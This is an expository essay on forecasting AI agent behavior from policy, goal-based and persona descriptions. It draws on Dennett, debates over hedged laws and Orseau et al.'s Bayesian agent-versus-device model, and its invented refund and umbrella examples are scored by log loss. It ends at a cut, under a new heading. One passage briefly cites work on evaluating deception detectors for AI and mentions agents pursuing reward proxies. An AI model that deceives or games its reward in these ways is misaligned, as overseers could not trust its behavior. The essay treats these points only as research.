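# Intentional, persona and policy descriptions as predictors of AI agent behavior

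## Three ways to describe an AI agent, and how to score their predictions

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually over many steps and with little human supervision. Some agents play games or drive robots. Others run on language models and write software, browse the web or deal with a company's customers. Anyone who uses an agent needs some idea of what it will do next. One way to predict this is to tabulate what the agent has done in each kind of situation. Another is to attribute goals and beliefs to the agent and work out what it would make sense to do given them. For agents that run on language models, a third way is to ask what sort of character the model is playing.

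These approaches yield, respectively, a policy description, an intentional description and a persona description of the agent. In familiar situations, the three usually lead to much the same forecast, because people draw all of them from the same past behavior. Their forecasts differ in new situations, which is also where a forecast is most useful, since nobody has yet seen what happens there.

### Agents, rewards and language models

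Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. In chess, for example, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Training pushes the agent toward a high expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

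Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. Many agents cannot see the whole state and must rely on what they have observed, so *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines a policy over the agent's entire past. The ordered record of everything the agent has observed and done is called a trajectory. The reward is part of the training setup, and the trained agent may pursue it or something that only correlated with it during training.

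A language model, by contrast, starts with pre-training, in which developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, web pages, computer code and conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. At this point the network will continue almost any document. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems. In a chat model, the text is a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network writes the Assistant's turns. To turn the model into an agent, developers add software that gives it tools and a memory and lets it act repeatedly.

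The notion of a policy also applies to language models. A model's input is all the text in its context, including instructions and the results of its earlier actions, and its output is a probability for each possible continuation.

### The policy description, and why nobody can read a complete one

A policy description summarizes behavior as a mapping from inputs to outputs, or as measured rates of behavior, without mentioning goals or character. "It refunds 95 percent of claims that come with a receipt" is a policy description. A policy description of a simple machine can be nearly complete. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the controller of a parking gate in eight representative rules. For example, the controller raises the gate if it is down and a car arrives, and lowers it if it is up and the car has cleared. Anyone who reads the rules can predict what the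 gate will do in the cases they cover.

Predicting a system from a table of its observed moves stops working even for very simple systems. Orseau and colleagues consider a toy system that moves in four directions on a grid and reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it. There are six kinds of cell, so the system can face 24 situations. A complete rule table needs only 24 entries, but there are 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) possible tables, and the observer has no entry for any situation they haven't watched. For a language model, the situations are all the texts it could receive.

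By definition, a complete policy would predict an agent's behavior as well as anything could. In a sense, the developer of a language model has one, because the network's weights determine how it responds. But the only practical way to get a prediction from the weights is to run the network on the exact input in question, which requires having that input and amounts to watching the behavior. Reading the weights can't yet replace running the network, because the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. The practical comparison is therefore between short summaries that each leave out nearly everything.

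*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examined whether a text about one language model helps other models match its choices. Ten models chose between two options on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should carry a rounded figure or the exact, awkward one. Other models then read a text about one of the ten and answered the same questions, and their agreement with it was scored on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Unrelated models scored about 0.89 without any such text, and a model tested twice matched itself at 0.979. A list of the first model's answers to the same 110 questions raised the other models' scores to between 0.955 and 0.960. Self-descriptions of 100 to 2,000 words brought no average gain, and neither did lists of the model's answers to other questions.

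Short texts succeeded in one condition, in which the researchers first gave a model its preferences through a written instruction of about 150 words. The self-description that model wrote moved other models 0.185 closer to it, compared with 0.198 for the instruction itself. The model had the instruction in its prompt while writing, so the comparison does not show why the other descriptions failed. But it is consistent with the idea that behavior can be summarized briefly when it comes from a short source, and that much behavior does not come from one.

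Any short description therefore needs an assumption about the cases it doesn't cover. For a policy description, the usual assumption is that the agent will act in a new case as it did in the most similar old ones, so predictions depend heavily on what counts as similar.

### Descriptions by goal and by character

An intentional description predicts a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts reasonably on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this approach the intentional stance. Its main appeal is brevity. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. That line is short partly because the reader has to supply the rules of Go and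 work out which moves are good. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple: "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting".

The other advantage of describing an agent by its goals is that an observer can reason about situations no one has tested. For this reason, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) regards beliefs and goals as the natural terms for forecasting agents. But these predictions can be wrong. For example, none of the parking gate's eight rules covers a car that arrives while the gate is coming down. Someone who thinks of the gate as trying to let cars through safely will expect it to go back up, but it has no instruction to do so.

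Economists face the same choice when they predict people's behavior. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, a statistical summary of past purchases gave little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car buyers want, and used those estimates to compute how buyers would respond to other tax rates. These predictions depend on how accurately the buyers' preferences were estimated.

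Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of that step. It takes recorded trajectories and finds a reward function under which the recorded actions would make sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behavior. Ng and Russell, who introduced the method in 2000, argued that a reward function is often a far more compact description than the policy itself. But it can still be large. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, on 110 million trips in Google Maps, fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to travelers' choices among routes. Many different reward functions also fit the same behavior. For example, setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it fits any behavior perfectly, but only restates the policy in terms of goals.

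A persona description predicts a language model's behavior by naming the character the model is enacting and that character's traits, such as "a careful junior clerk" or "a sarcastic teenager". Such a description is also intentional, because a careful clerk has beliefs and wants things, but it ascribes these to the character rather than to the network. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a network can write. They consider it risky to ascribe goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, just as a reader ascribes goals to people in a novel.

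The persona description also differs from the intentional one in that its predictions come from how similar characters behave in the human writing the network was trained on, rather than from which action would serve a goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to close as many customer complaints as possible. The intentional description predicts that it will approve a doubtful claim if that is the quickest way to close the file. If the agent is instead described as a careful clerk, the prediction is that it will pass the claim to a supervisor and probably apologize for the delay, even though the apology serves no particular goal.

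Persona descriptions are useful because it is hard to ascribe beliefs directly to language models. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A forecaster using a persona description can treat such a shift as a change of character. But the forecaster then has to know which character will appear in the new situation, and that can be as hard as the original problem.

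### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers call a situation out of distribution when it differs in kind from the data they are comparing it with. They don't always compare it with the same data, and each kind of novelty worsens the three descriptions' predictions to different degrees.

The phrase most often means new to the agent's training. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use, and add that the label alone does not identify what changed. The change could be in the agent's starting situations, its observations, the mechanism that carries out its policy, the environment's responses, or the reward. An agent that copes with one of these changes may fail under another. Language models complicate this because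 they go through several kinds of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pre-training but new to the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. Developers often don't publish their pre-training data, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether an input is new to the model's training.

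A situation can also be missing from the observer's records, even though the agent may have met it thousands of times in training. This leaves a gap in a policy description but may make no difference to the agent. Evaluators face this problem whenever they extrapolate from a test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in the planning track of a 2025 agent challenge, mean scores were 11.3 points lower on the private test than on the public one, although the ranking of the teams stayed largely the same.

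Finally, someone may intervene by directly setting something that other causes used to determine. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses treatments for a disease influenced by blood pressure. An observer has complete records of its choices and their results. The AI must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. That level may be common in the records, but there it arose from its natural causes rather than from a drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs for the AI that both fit the records exactly but lead to opposite treatments for these patients.

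### Log loss and an invented refund agent

To compare descriptions fairly, a forecaster has to turn each into probabilities and score them against what the agent does. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. (Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, whose unit is about 1.44 bits.) A forecast of 0.5 on a yes-or-no outcome always has a loss of 1 bit. A more confident forecast has a lower loss if it is right, but the loss rises steeply with confidence if it is wrong, and is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating honest probabilities.

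Suppose a company uses a language model agent to process refunds, and observers have seen it handle only claims under 50 dollars. They have no record of how it treats larger claims, though its training may have included some. The policy summary doesn't cover large claims, so a forecaster relying on it gives a refund a probability of 0.5. The intentional description, that the agent wants satisfied customers and believes most claims are honest, suggests 0.8. The persona description, a careful junior clerk, suggests 0.2. Ten larger claims then come in, and the agent refunds seven.

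| Description | Forecast of a refund | Loss for each refund | Loss for each refusal | Average over ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Intentional | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Persona | 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 1.72 bits |

The intentional forecast's average score is (7 × 0.32 + 3 × 2.32) / 10 = 0.92. The best possible constant forecast, 0.7, would have scored 0.88.

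The intentional description scores best, but it beats the policy summary by only 0.78 bits across all ten claims, which amounts to odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favor. If the agent had refunded six claims instead of seven, the intentional forecast would have averaged 1.12 bits per claim and scored worse than the policy summary. A fair coin comes up heads seven or more times in ten about 17 percent of the time.

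The persona forecast trails the intentional one by 8 bits, or odds of 256 to 1. That gap would be decisive if the ten claims were independent tests of the two forecasts, but they may well not be. If all ten came in the same week, under the same instructions and about the same faulty kettle, they are closer to one observation than to ten. Log loss scores probabilities, so the result also depends on how a forecaster turns each description into a probability. Another forecaster might have thought that a careful clerk with a valid receipt would usually pay, and said 0.6. That forecast averages 0.91 bits, and with it the persona description scores best.

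## Philosophical arguments about prediction from beliefs and goals

Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about humans, over the assumption that a system will act reasonably on its beliefs and goals. Some think predictions based on this assumption work so well that their success settles whether a system has beliefs. Others think the assumption allows so many exceptions that it has almost no content.

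### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. A cook uses a simple version of this to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

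The third strategy is the intentional stance, and Dennett gives rules for which beliefs and desires to ascribe. The observer ascribes belief in every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. The observer also ascribes basic desires, such as for food and the absence of pain, and desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to satisfy them. These rules keep the observer from inventing beliefs to fit whatever the agent does. A false belief, for instance, needs a "special genealogy", an account of how the agent came to hold it, such as hearing it from a clever and apparently honest friend.

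Dennett uses the success of this strategy to argue that the systems it works on really have beliefs. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, later developed the second premise. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Observers can predict some systems reliably, and in a great variety of situations, by treating them as rational agents.
2. Nobody can predict pure randomness, so there must be a real pattern in these systems' behavior.
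3. Only an observer who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see this pattern.
4. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than behaving in such a pattern.
5. These systems therefore have beliefs and desires.

To support the first and third premises, Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who predicts everything by physics. Both watch Mrs. Gardner take a phone call. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the movements of everything involved, including a slowdown at an intersection that prevented a collision with another car. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who has missed that countless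 different physical events would have led to the same outcome.

The strategy is much weaker on details. It won't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, and Dennett estimates that in chess it usually rules out about 90 percent of the legal moves without singling one out.

The first premise also has to be limited to predictions that the observer couldn't already make without ascribing beliefs. Someone could claim that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and could then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

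The fourth premise is the most disputed. Dennett admitted in 1981 that earlier versions of the argument had persuaded few people. As Dennett describes the dispute, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, while Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether. Both still agreed that attributing beliefs to people predicts their behavior very well. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to settle the fourth premise, because the first is reason enough to use the strategy. However, the first premise needs evidence for each kind of system. Dennett explains the strategy's success with people by saying that evolution made them roughly rational, which doesn't apply to a system with a different history.

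### Patterns as short descriptions

The second premise relies on an exact definition of a pattern. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can be transmitted by listing the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits and works for any such picture. Dennett says the picture contains a pattern if some description reproduces it exactly in fewer bits. In his example pictures, every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars, except that a computer has changed some dots at random. Such a picture can be described by giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions.

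The exceptions can take up most of the description. If 1 percent of the dots have the wrong color, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to record which ones. If 25 percent are wrong, it needs about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, it needs all 900, so the rule saves no bits. A forecaster who uses the bar rule to guess the dots one at a time, giving the expected color a probability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.5 respectively, would have the same total log loss in bits. A rule with many exceptions can therefore still describe a real pattern, but the exceptions add bits to both the description and the forecaster's loss.

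Dennett makes a similar point with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Each bets on what comes next, choosing odds that allow for a certain rate of errors. If both patterns are real, both gamblers get rich. Brown's pattern may be complicated and fail only 5 percent of the time, while Jones's is cruder but so easy to use that Jones can place more bets.

Suppose Brown and Jones are betting on the behavior of a woman called Ella, and each ascribes somewhat different beliefs to her. Their records over the years may be about equally good, yet Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that in such a case there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even after the event has shown whose forecast was right. This possibility is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on forecasts,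 because a good average record may not show whom to trust in the case that matters most.

### The hedge and the charge that it is empty

Intentional forecasts depend on the generalization that, other things being equal, an agent who wants an outcome and believes that an act will bring it about will do the act. Without the qualification "other things being equal", the generalization is false, because people forget things or want something else more. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss Stephen Schiffer's simpler version, that a person who wants something will take steps to get it. They agree with Schiffer that psychology probably can't list all the exceptions in its own terms, because some arise from physical conditions in the brain that don't correspond to any belief or desire.

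But with the hedge, the generalization may mean only that people act on their desires except when they don't. Earman and Roberts describe the same dilemma in economics, crediting it to Marc Lange. The claim that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays constant is false, because a natural disaster or mass irrationality can keep prices from rising. Adding "unless something interferes" avoids these counterexamples but may make the claim trivial. It also makes the claim hard to test, since nobody knows in advance what would count against it. Earman and Roberts compare this to astrologers who say that the time of birth determines personality, other things being equal, and that only qualified astrologers can tell when other things are equal.

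Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, had already offered a defense by arguing that every science except basic physics has laws with exceptions. In economics, for example, Gresham's law is a generalization about monetary exchanges, but exchanges made with dollar bills, checks or strings of wampum have almost nothing physically in common. If a law connects one kind of event to another, each physical form of the first kind has to produce some physical form of the second through its own physical process. Where one form fails to do so, the law has an exception, even though no law of physics has been broken. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate subject, but they would then have no general law left. The same goes for psychology, where people sometimes physically fail to do what they intend.

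Dennett illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells changes in steps. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all others will be off. This rule has no exceptions. Some groups of cells hold together and appear to travel, such as the glider, a five-cell shape that moves diagonally. "Gliders keep moving" is a useful generalization, but it holds only if nothing gets in the way. When a glider runs into debris, the rule for single cells explains exactly what happens to it.

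Fodor's defense shows that exceptions count no more against psychology than against other sciences, but it does not establish which exceptions a hedge may cover. Earman and Roberts accept that sciences outside basic physics have no strict laws. They conclude that these sciences should do without laws and make definite statistical claims, such as that two quantities are correlated in a certain population when certain other factors are held constant. They cite Paige's research, which related farmers' political activity between 1948 and 1970 to economic relations in farming societies while controlling for factors such as how close progressive urban parties were. Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, is more sympathetic to hedged laws but similarly proposes replacing the vague clause with the conditions in the statistical model behind a generalization.

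In 1991, Fodor and Schiffer debated whether there are psychological laws hedged with "other things being equal". Fischer Servi (2005) reconstructs the exchange in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*. On the initial proposal, a hedged law is true if every brain state that can amount to a given desire has a "completer", a further condition that together with it guarantees the act. Schiffer objected that some of these brain states may have no completer. Fodor replied that the law can still be true if such a brain state has completers for many other laws about the same desire. But Earman and Roberts report that Mott found this would also make absurd laws true, such as "Thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal", because the brain states behind thirst have completers for many genuine laws about thirst. Silverberg blocks this example by also requiring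 that "sufficiently many" of the brain states have completers for the law in question. Earman and Roberts share Silverberg's own worry that this phrase is as vague as the hedge.

### When a hedge is legitimate

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a more practical standard, that a hedged law is not empty if, whenever it fails, some independent factor explains the failure. A factor is independent if it also explains something else, so nobody can invent it just to rescue the law. For example, a stroke explains why a person who wanted a glass of water didn't get up to fetch it, and it also explains the person's slurred speech and brain scan results.

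Earman and Roberts showed that the proposal can accept a claim that links unrelated properties. One such claim is that spherical objects conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains the failure and also explains other things, such as how the sphere responds to heat, so the claim passes. Fischer Servi shows that a claim that depression leads to cancer could pass in the same way. Scoring forecasts exposes such claims, because learning that an object is spherical does not improve predictions of whether it conducts.

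Earman and Roberts also worry that a whole scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as new data come in. They see no way to rule this out unless scientists can state a law's content before they test it.

These arguments suggest a test that applies equally to policy, intentional and persona descriptions. Forecasters must state any hedge before the event, in terms that someone can check without knowing the outcome, and must lower their confidence to reflect any remaining uncertainty. The gamblers meet the second requirement when they set odds that allow for errors, and Bayesian models of agents meet it by including an explicit error rate.

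Suppose a woman wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will do that. She takes one on eight of ten rainy mornings. Each morning, three forecasters give a probability that she will take it. The first says 0.99 and has an excuse for each miss, the second says 0.8 and makes no excuses, and the third says 0.5.

| Forecast each morning | Loss on eight hits | Loss on two misses | Total | Total if misses are excused |
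|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 bits | 13.29 bits | 13.40 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.8 | 2.58 bits | 4.64 bits | 7.22 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.5 | 8.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 10.00 bits | 8.00 bits |

The forecaster who said 0.99 scores worse than the one who said 0.5, and trails the one who said 0.8 by about 6.2 bits, or odds of 73 to 1. Excusing the misses puts the 0.99 forecaster ahead, but it would do the same for anyone who predicted the act with near certainty, however often it failed to happen. In the long run, a forecast of 0.99 beats one of 0.8 only if the act fails less than about once in 15 times.

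The excuses may well be true. Perhaps the umbrella was at her office on both mornings she went without it. Anyone could look in the hall before she left, so a forecaster who had said beforehand "0.99 if the umbrella is in the hall, 0.01 if it isn't" would have lost only 0.15 bits over the ten days. If nobody can look, but the forecaster knows the umbrella is missing about one morning in five, the right forecast is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. A hedge that nobody can check therefore predicts no better than a constant forecast of about 0.8.

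This test is stricter than Pietroski and Rey's because even a true and independent explanation doesn't cancel a loss once the event has happened. It can only improve the next forecast. Rare disasters such as strokes add little to the average loss. If they spoil one case in a hundred, a forecaster who says 0.99 loses about 0.08 bits per case on average. A steady supply of excuses is a bigger problem. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and who then explains that fantasy by something else again. Each addition makes the description longer, until it is no shorter than a plain list of what she did.

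### The usual excuse for each description

When an AI agent does something unexpected, people who use an intentional description tend to say that it couldn't do what it wanted or that it believed something false. Suppose the refund agent wants satisfied customers but refuses a valid claim. It may have mistaken the receipt for a forgery. That explanation is fair if the forecaster had said beforehand that a fraud warning in the customer's file would change the forecast, and the file contained one. Incapacity is easier to check, because the company can order the agent to pay some test claims and see whether the payments go through. If one in four fails for technical reasons, a 0.8 forecast of payment should drop to 0.6.

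When a forecast from a persona description fails, someone can excuse it by saying that the network played the character badly or slipped into another one. Some people give the same explanation when chat models make mistakes that no human would make. This excuse is harder to check, since the failed forecast is often the only sign of bad acting. But a forecaster can measure beforehand how often the network drops the character in unrelated tasks. Suppose it does so one time in ten, and the forecaster has no idea what it will do then and so gives payment a 0.5 chance in those cases. The careful clerk's 0.2 chance of paying a large claim becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.23.

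When a prediction from a policy description fails, the forecaster can always say that the case was "not in the data", because every new case differs from the old ones in some way, even if only in its date. To make this a proper hedge rather than an excuse, the forecaster has to state in advance which cases the description covers, for example claims under 50 dollars with a receipt, and whether "the data" means the agent's training data or the observer's records. The forecaster also has to give a probability for cases the description doesn't cover, even if it is only 0.5. Otherwise a forecaster could keep an excellent record by making no predictions about unfamiliar cases.

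## Bayesian comparison of agent and device models

Dennett left observers to judge when it is useful to treat something as a rational agent. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, turns that judgment into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two families of models. Devices map inputs directly to outputs, which makes them a formal version of the policy description. Agents choose whatever best serves some goal, as in the intentional description. The observer calculates the probability of the whole record under each family, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

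### How the calculation works

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to test. Each family is therefore a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that its members give to the recorded actions. If device d starts with weight w_d, the device mixture is

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, d),

where the sum runs over all devices. Members that predict well gain weight as the record grows, and the others lose it.

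Orseau and colleagues tried this on their toy grid system, in a small maze with four colored balloons in fixed positions. A "context" is the system's last move combined with the kind of cell in front of it, and there are 24 of them. The device mixture gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for the four actions in each context. Averaging over these sets gives an action a predicted probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4), where n is the number of times the system has been in that context and m is the number of those times it took that action. In a context the system has never faced, every action gets 1/4.

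The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the observer uses a map of the maze to work out the best action in every cell, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 everywhere else. Real agents make mistakes, so the model includes an error rate ε. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. Nobody knows ε beforehand, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1, again with equal weight. If every step has a single best action and the system takes it k times in T steps, the record gets a probability of

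1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T−k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. This also amounts to a simple forecasting rule, because after k best actions in t steps the model gives the next best action a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2). The agent mixture M_g is the average of the four goals' results.

Finally, the observer gives the two families equal prior probability, so that

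P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

### A ten-step example

Suppose the system is already moving along a straight corridor and takes ten more steps toward the red balloon without reaching it. The other balloons are behind the system. Going forward is always the single best action for reaching the red balloon, so the record has probability 1/11 under that goal. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/44. The other three goals add almost nothing to this, since every step was a mistake for them.

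For the devices, all ten steps have the same context, an empty cell ahead and a last move in the same direction. The mixture's forecasts for going forward are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. Their product is 6/1716, or 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

If the corridor is replaced by a staircase, the system faces a wall after every move and has to alternate between going up and going right. The agent likelihood is still 1/44. But the steps are split evenly between two contexts, and the device mixture has to learn the correct move separately in each. The probability of five repetitions in one context is 6/336, so the device likelihood is (6/336)², or 1/3136.

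| Path | Agent likelihood | Device likelihood | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor, one balloon ahead | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| Straight corridor, all four balloons ahead | 1/11 | 1/286 | 0.96 |
| Staircase, one balloon ahead | 1/44 | 1/3136 | 0.99 |

In the middle row the observer is more confident that the system has a goal, but has no idea which goal it is.

The example also shows where the two families' forecasts differ. After ten steps along the straight corridor, the agent model for the red balloon assigns a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, to another best action. If the corridor continues, the device mixture assigns the same action 11/14, or 0.79, so it hardly matters which forecast the observer uses. If the corridor turns a corner, the system faces a wall for the first time, and the device forecast drops to 0.25 while the agent forecast remains 0.92. Weighting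 the device forecast by its probability of 0.13 and the agent forecast by its probability of 0.87 gives a combined forecast of about 0.83.

### Results in the maze

Orseau and colleagues moved the system along paths they chose and computed each path's negative log likelihood under both mixtures. This is the total log loss over the path, in nats.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
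| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps where 36 sufficed | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

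Pure guessing, which gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4, loses about 1.39 per step. For the circling system that comes to 34.7, a lower loss than the agent mixture's, so no balloon explains the circles. On the long detour, the agent mixture lost 1.09 per step and the device mixture lost 1.27. Neither forecast was good, but the system counted as an agent because the device forecast was worse.

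For the random walk, guessing would have given a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either mixture. The method still assigns a probability of 0.92 to the system being a device, because the formula splits all the probability between the two families and leaves none for "neither". A high probability for one family therefore doesn't show that its forecasts are good.

The system also counted as a device when it followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an observer might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but they argue that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes it without any goal. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in the agent mixture, so the calculation did not test the wall-avoiding description.

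Since the researchers picked the paths, these results mainly show that the method agrees with their own sense of what looks purposeful. The researchers suggest comparing the method with other people's judgments next.

### The switching prior

People often change their minds halfway, as Baker and colleagues pointed out in work on how observers infer goals. In one of the maze paths, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Under an agent model with one fixed goal, much of this path counts as mistakes. The agent model's loss is 92.1, against 64.5 for the device mixture, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the system is a device.

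To allow for changes of mind, Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, a technique from data compression. At step t, the model gives a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal and t/(t + 1) to keeping the current one. Changes become less likely the longer the record gets, so the model doesn't pay much for an option the agent never uses. For an agent that keeps one goal for 100 steps, the extra loss is at most the natural logarithm of 101, or 4.6. A change costs about as much. With four goals, switching at step 20 adds roughly ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4. (This prior didn't combine well with the averaging over error rates, so the researchers used 50 fixed rates instead.)

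Allowing the agent mixture to switch goals reduced its loss on the same path from 92.1 to 30.3, and changed the verdict from near-certainty that the system was a device to near-certainty that it was an agent. The switching prior in effect adds "unless it changes its mind" to the agent description, with a penalty for switching that is fixed in advance. A model that switched goals at every step would soon lose more from the penalty than it gained in fit.

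### How the choice of models decides the verdict

Data can overcome the assumption of equal prior probabilities more easily than the choice of which models go into each family. An observer who thinks that only one system in a hundred is an agent would put the probability of an agent at 0.42 instead of 0.99 after the ten steps up the staircase, but would still be convinced by odds of 98,000 to 1.

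In the staircase example, the device mixture did badly because it treats every context separately and gives no special weight to simple rules. An observer could add one such rule, "at a wall, go up if you last went right, and right if you last went up", with the same allowance for errors that the agents have. If this rule gets 5 percent of the device mixture's weight, the probability of "agent" falls from 0.99 to 0.82. If it gets a quarter, as each balloon does in the agent mixture, the probability falls to 0.50. More steps up the same staircase won't help the observer tell agent from device, because the rule and the goal predict the same moves.

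The agent family has a similar weakness. In its models, mistakes are random and equally likely in every situation. But a weak chess player who wants to win overlooks the same kind of threat again and again, and a model with a single error rate can't use that pattern to predict the next oversight.

One way to avoid picking models by hand is to include every device that a computer could simulate. Orseau and colleagues discuss Ray Solomonoff's mixture of this kind, in which a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. If one of these devices describes the system correctly, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that device's by at most ℓ bits, no matter how long the record is.

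However, a mixture of device models also contains devices that plan. A program can include a general planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions, followed by a description of the goal. That program is a device, since it maps inputs to outputs, and it is longer than the agent description of the same system only by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 2,000 bits, the device mixture's total prediction loss can exceed the agent mixture's by at most about 2,000 bits. Over a million steps that is at most about 0.002 bits per step, so the two mixtures make practically the same forecasts. The planner's length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command it could be a handful of bits, and the agent mixture would then never predict much better than the device mixture, even for an obvious goal-seeker.

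Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes devices for computing time, including the time they spend planning. This creates the opposite problem. The prior doesn't penalize agent models for planning, and an observer can describe any device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does, so everything may look like an agent. As a possible remedy, Orseau and colleagues propose counting the goal's length twice, which gives a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ. A rule table for the maze has 24 entries of 2 bits each, so the penalty for a goal that merely copied it would rise from 48 bits to 96, while the penalty for "reach the red balloon" would rise from 2 bits to 4. This penalizes copied goals, but it also penalizes real goals that take a lot of describing, such as the route preferences of travelers in Google Maps, and the argument doesn't justify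 a factor of two in particular. The maze experiments used neither of these general priors.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

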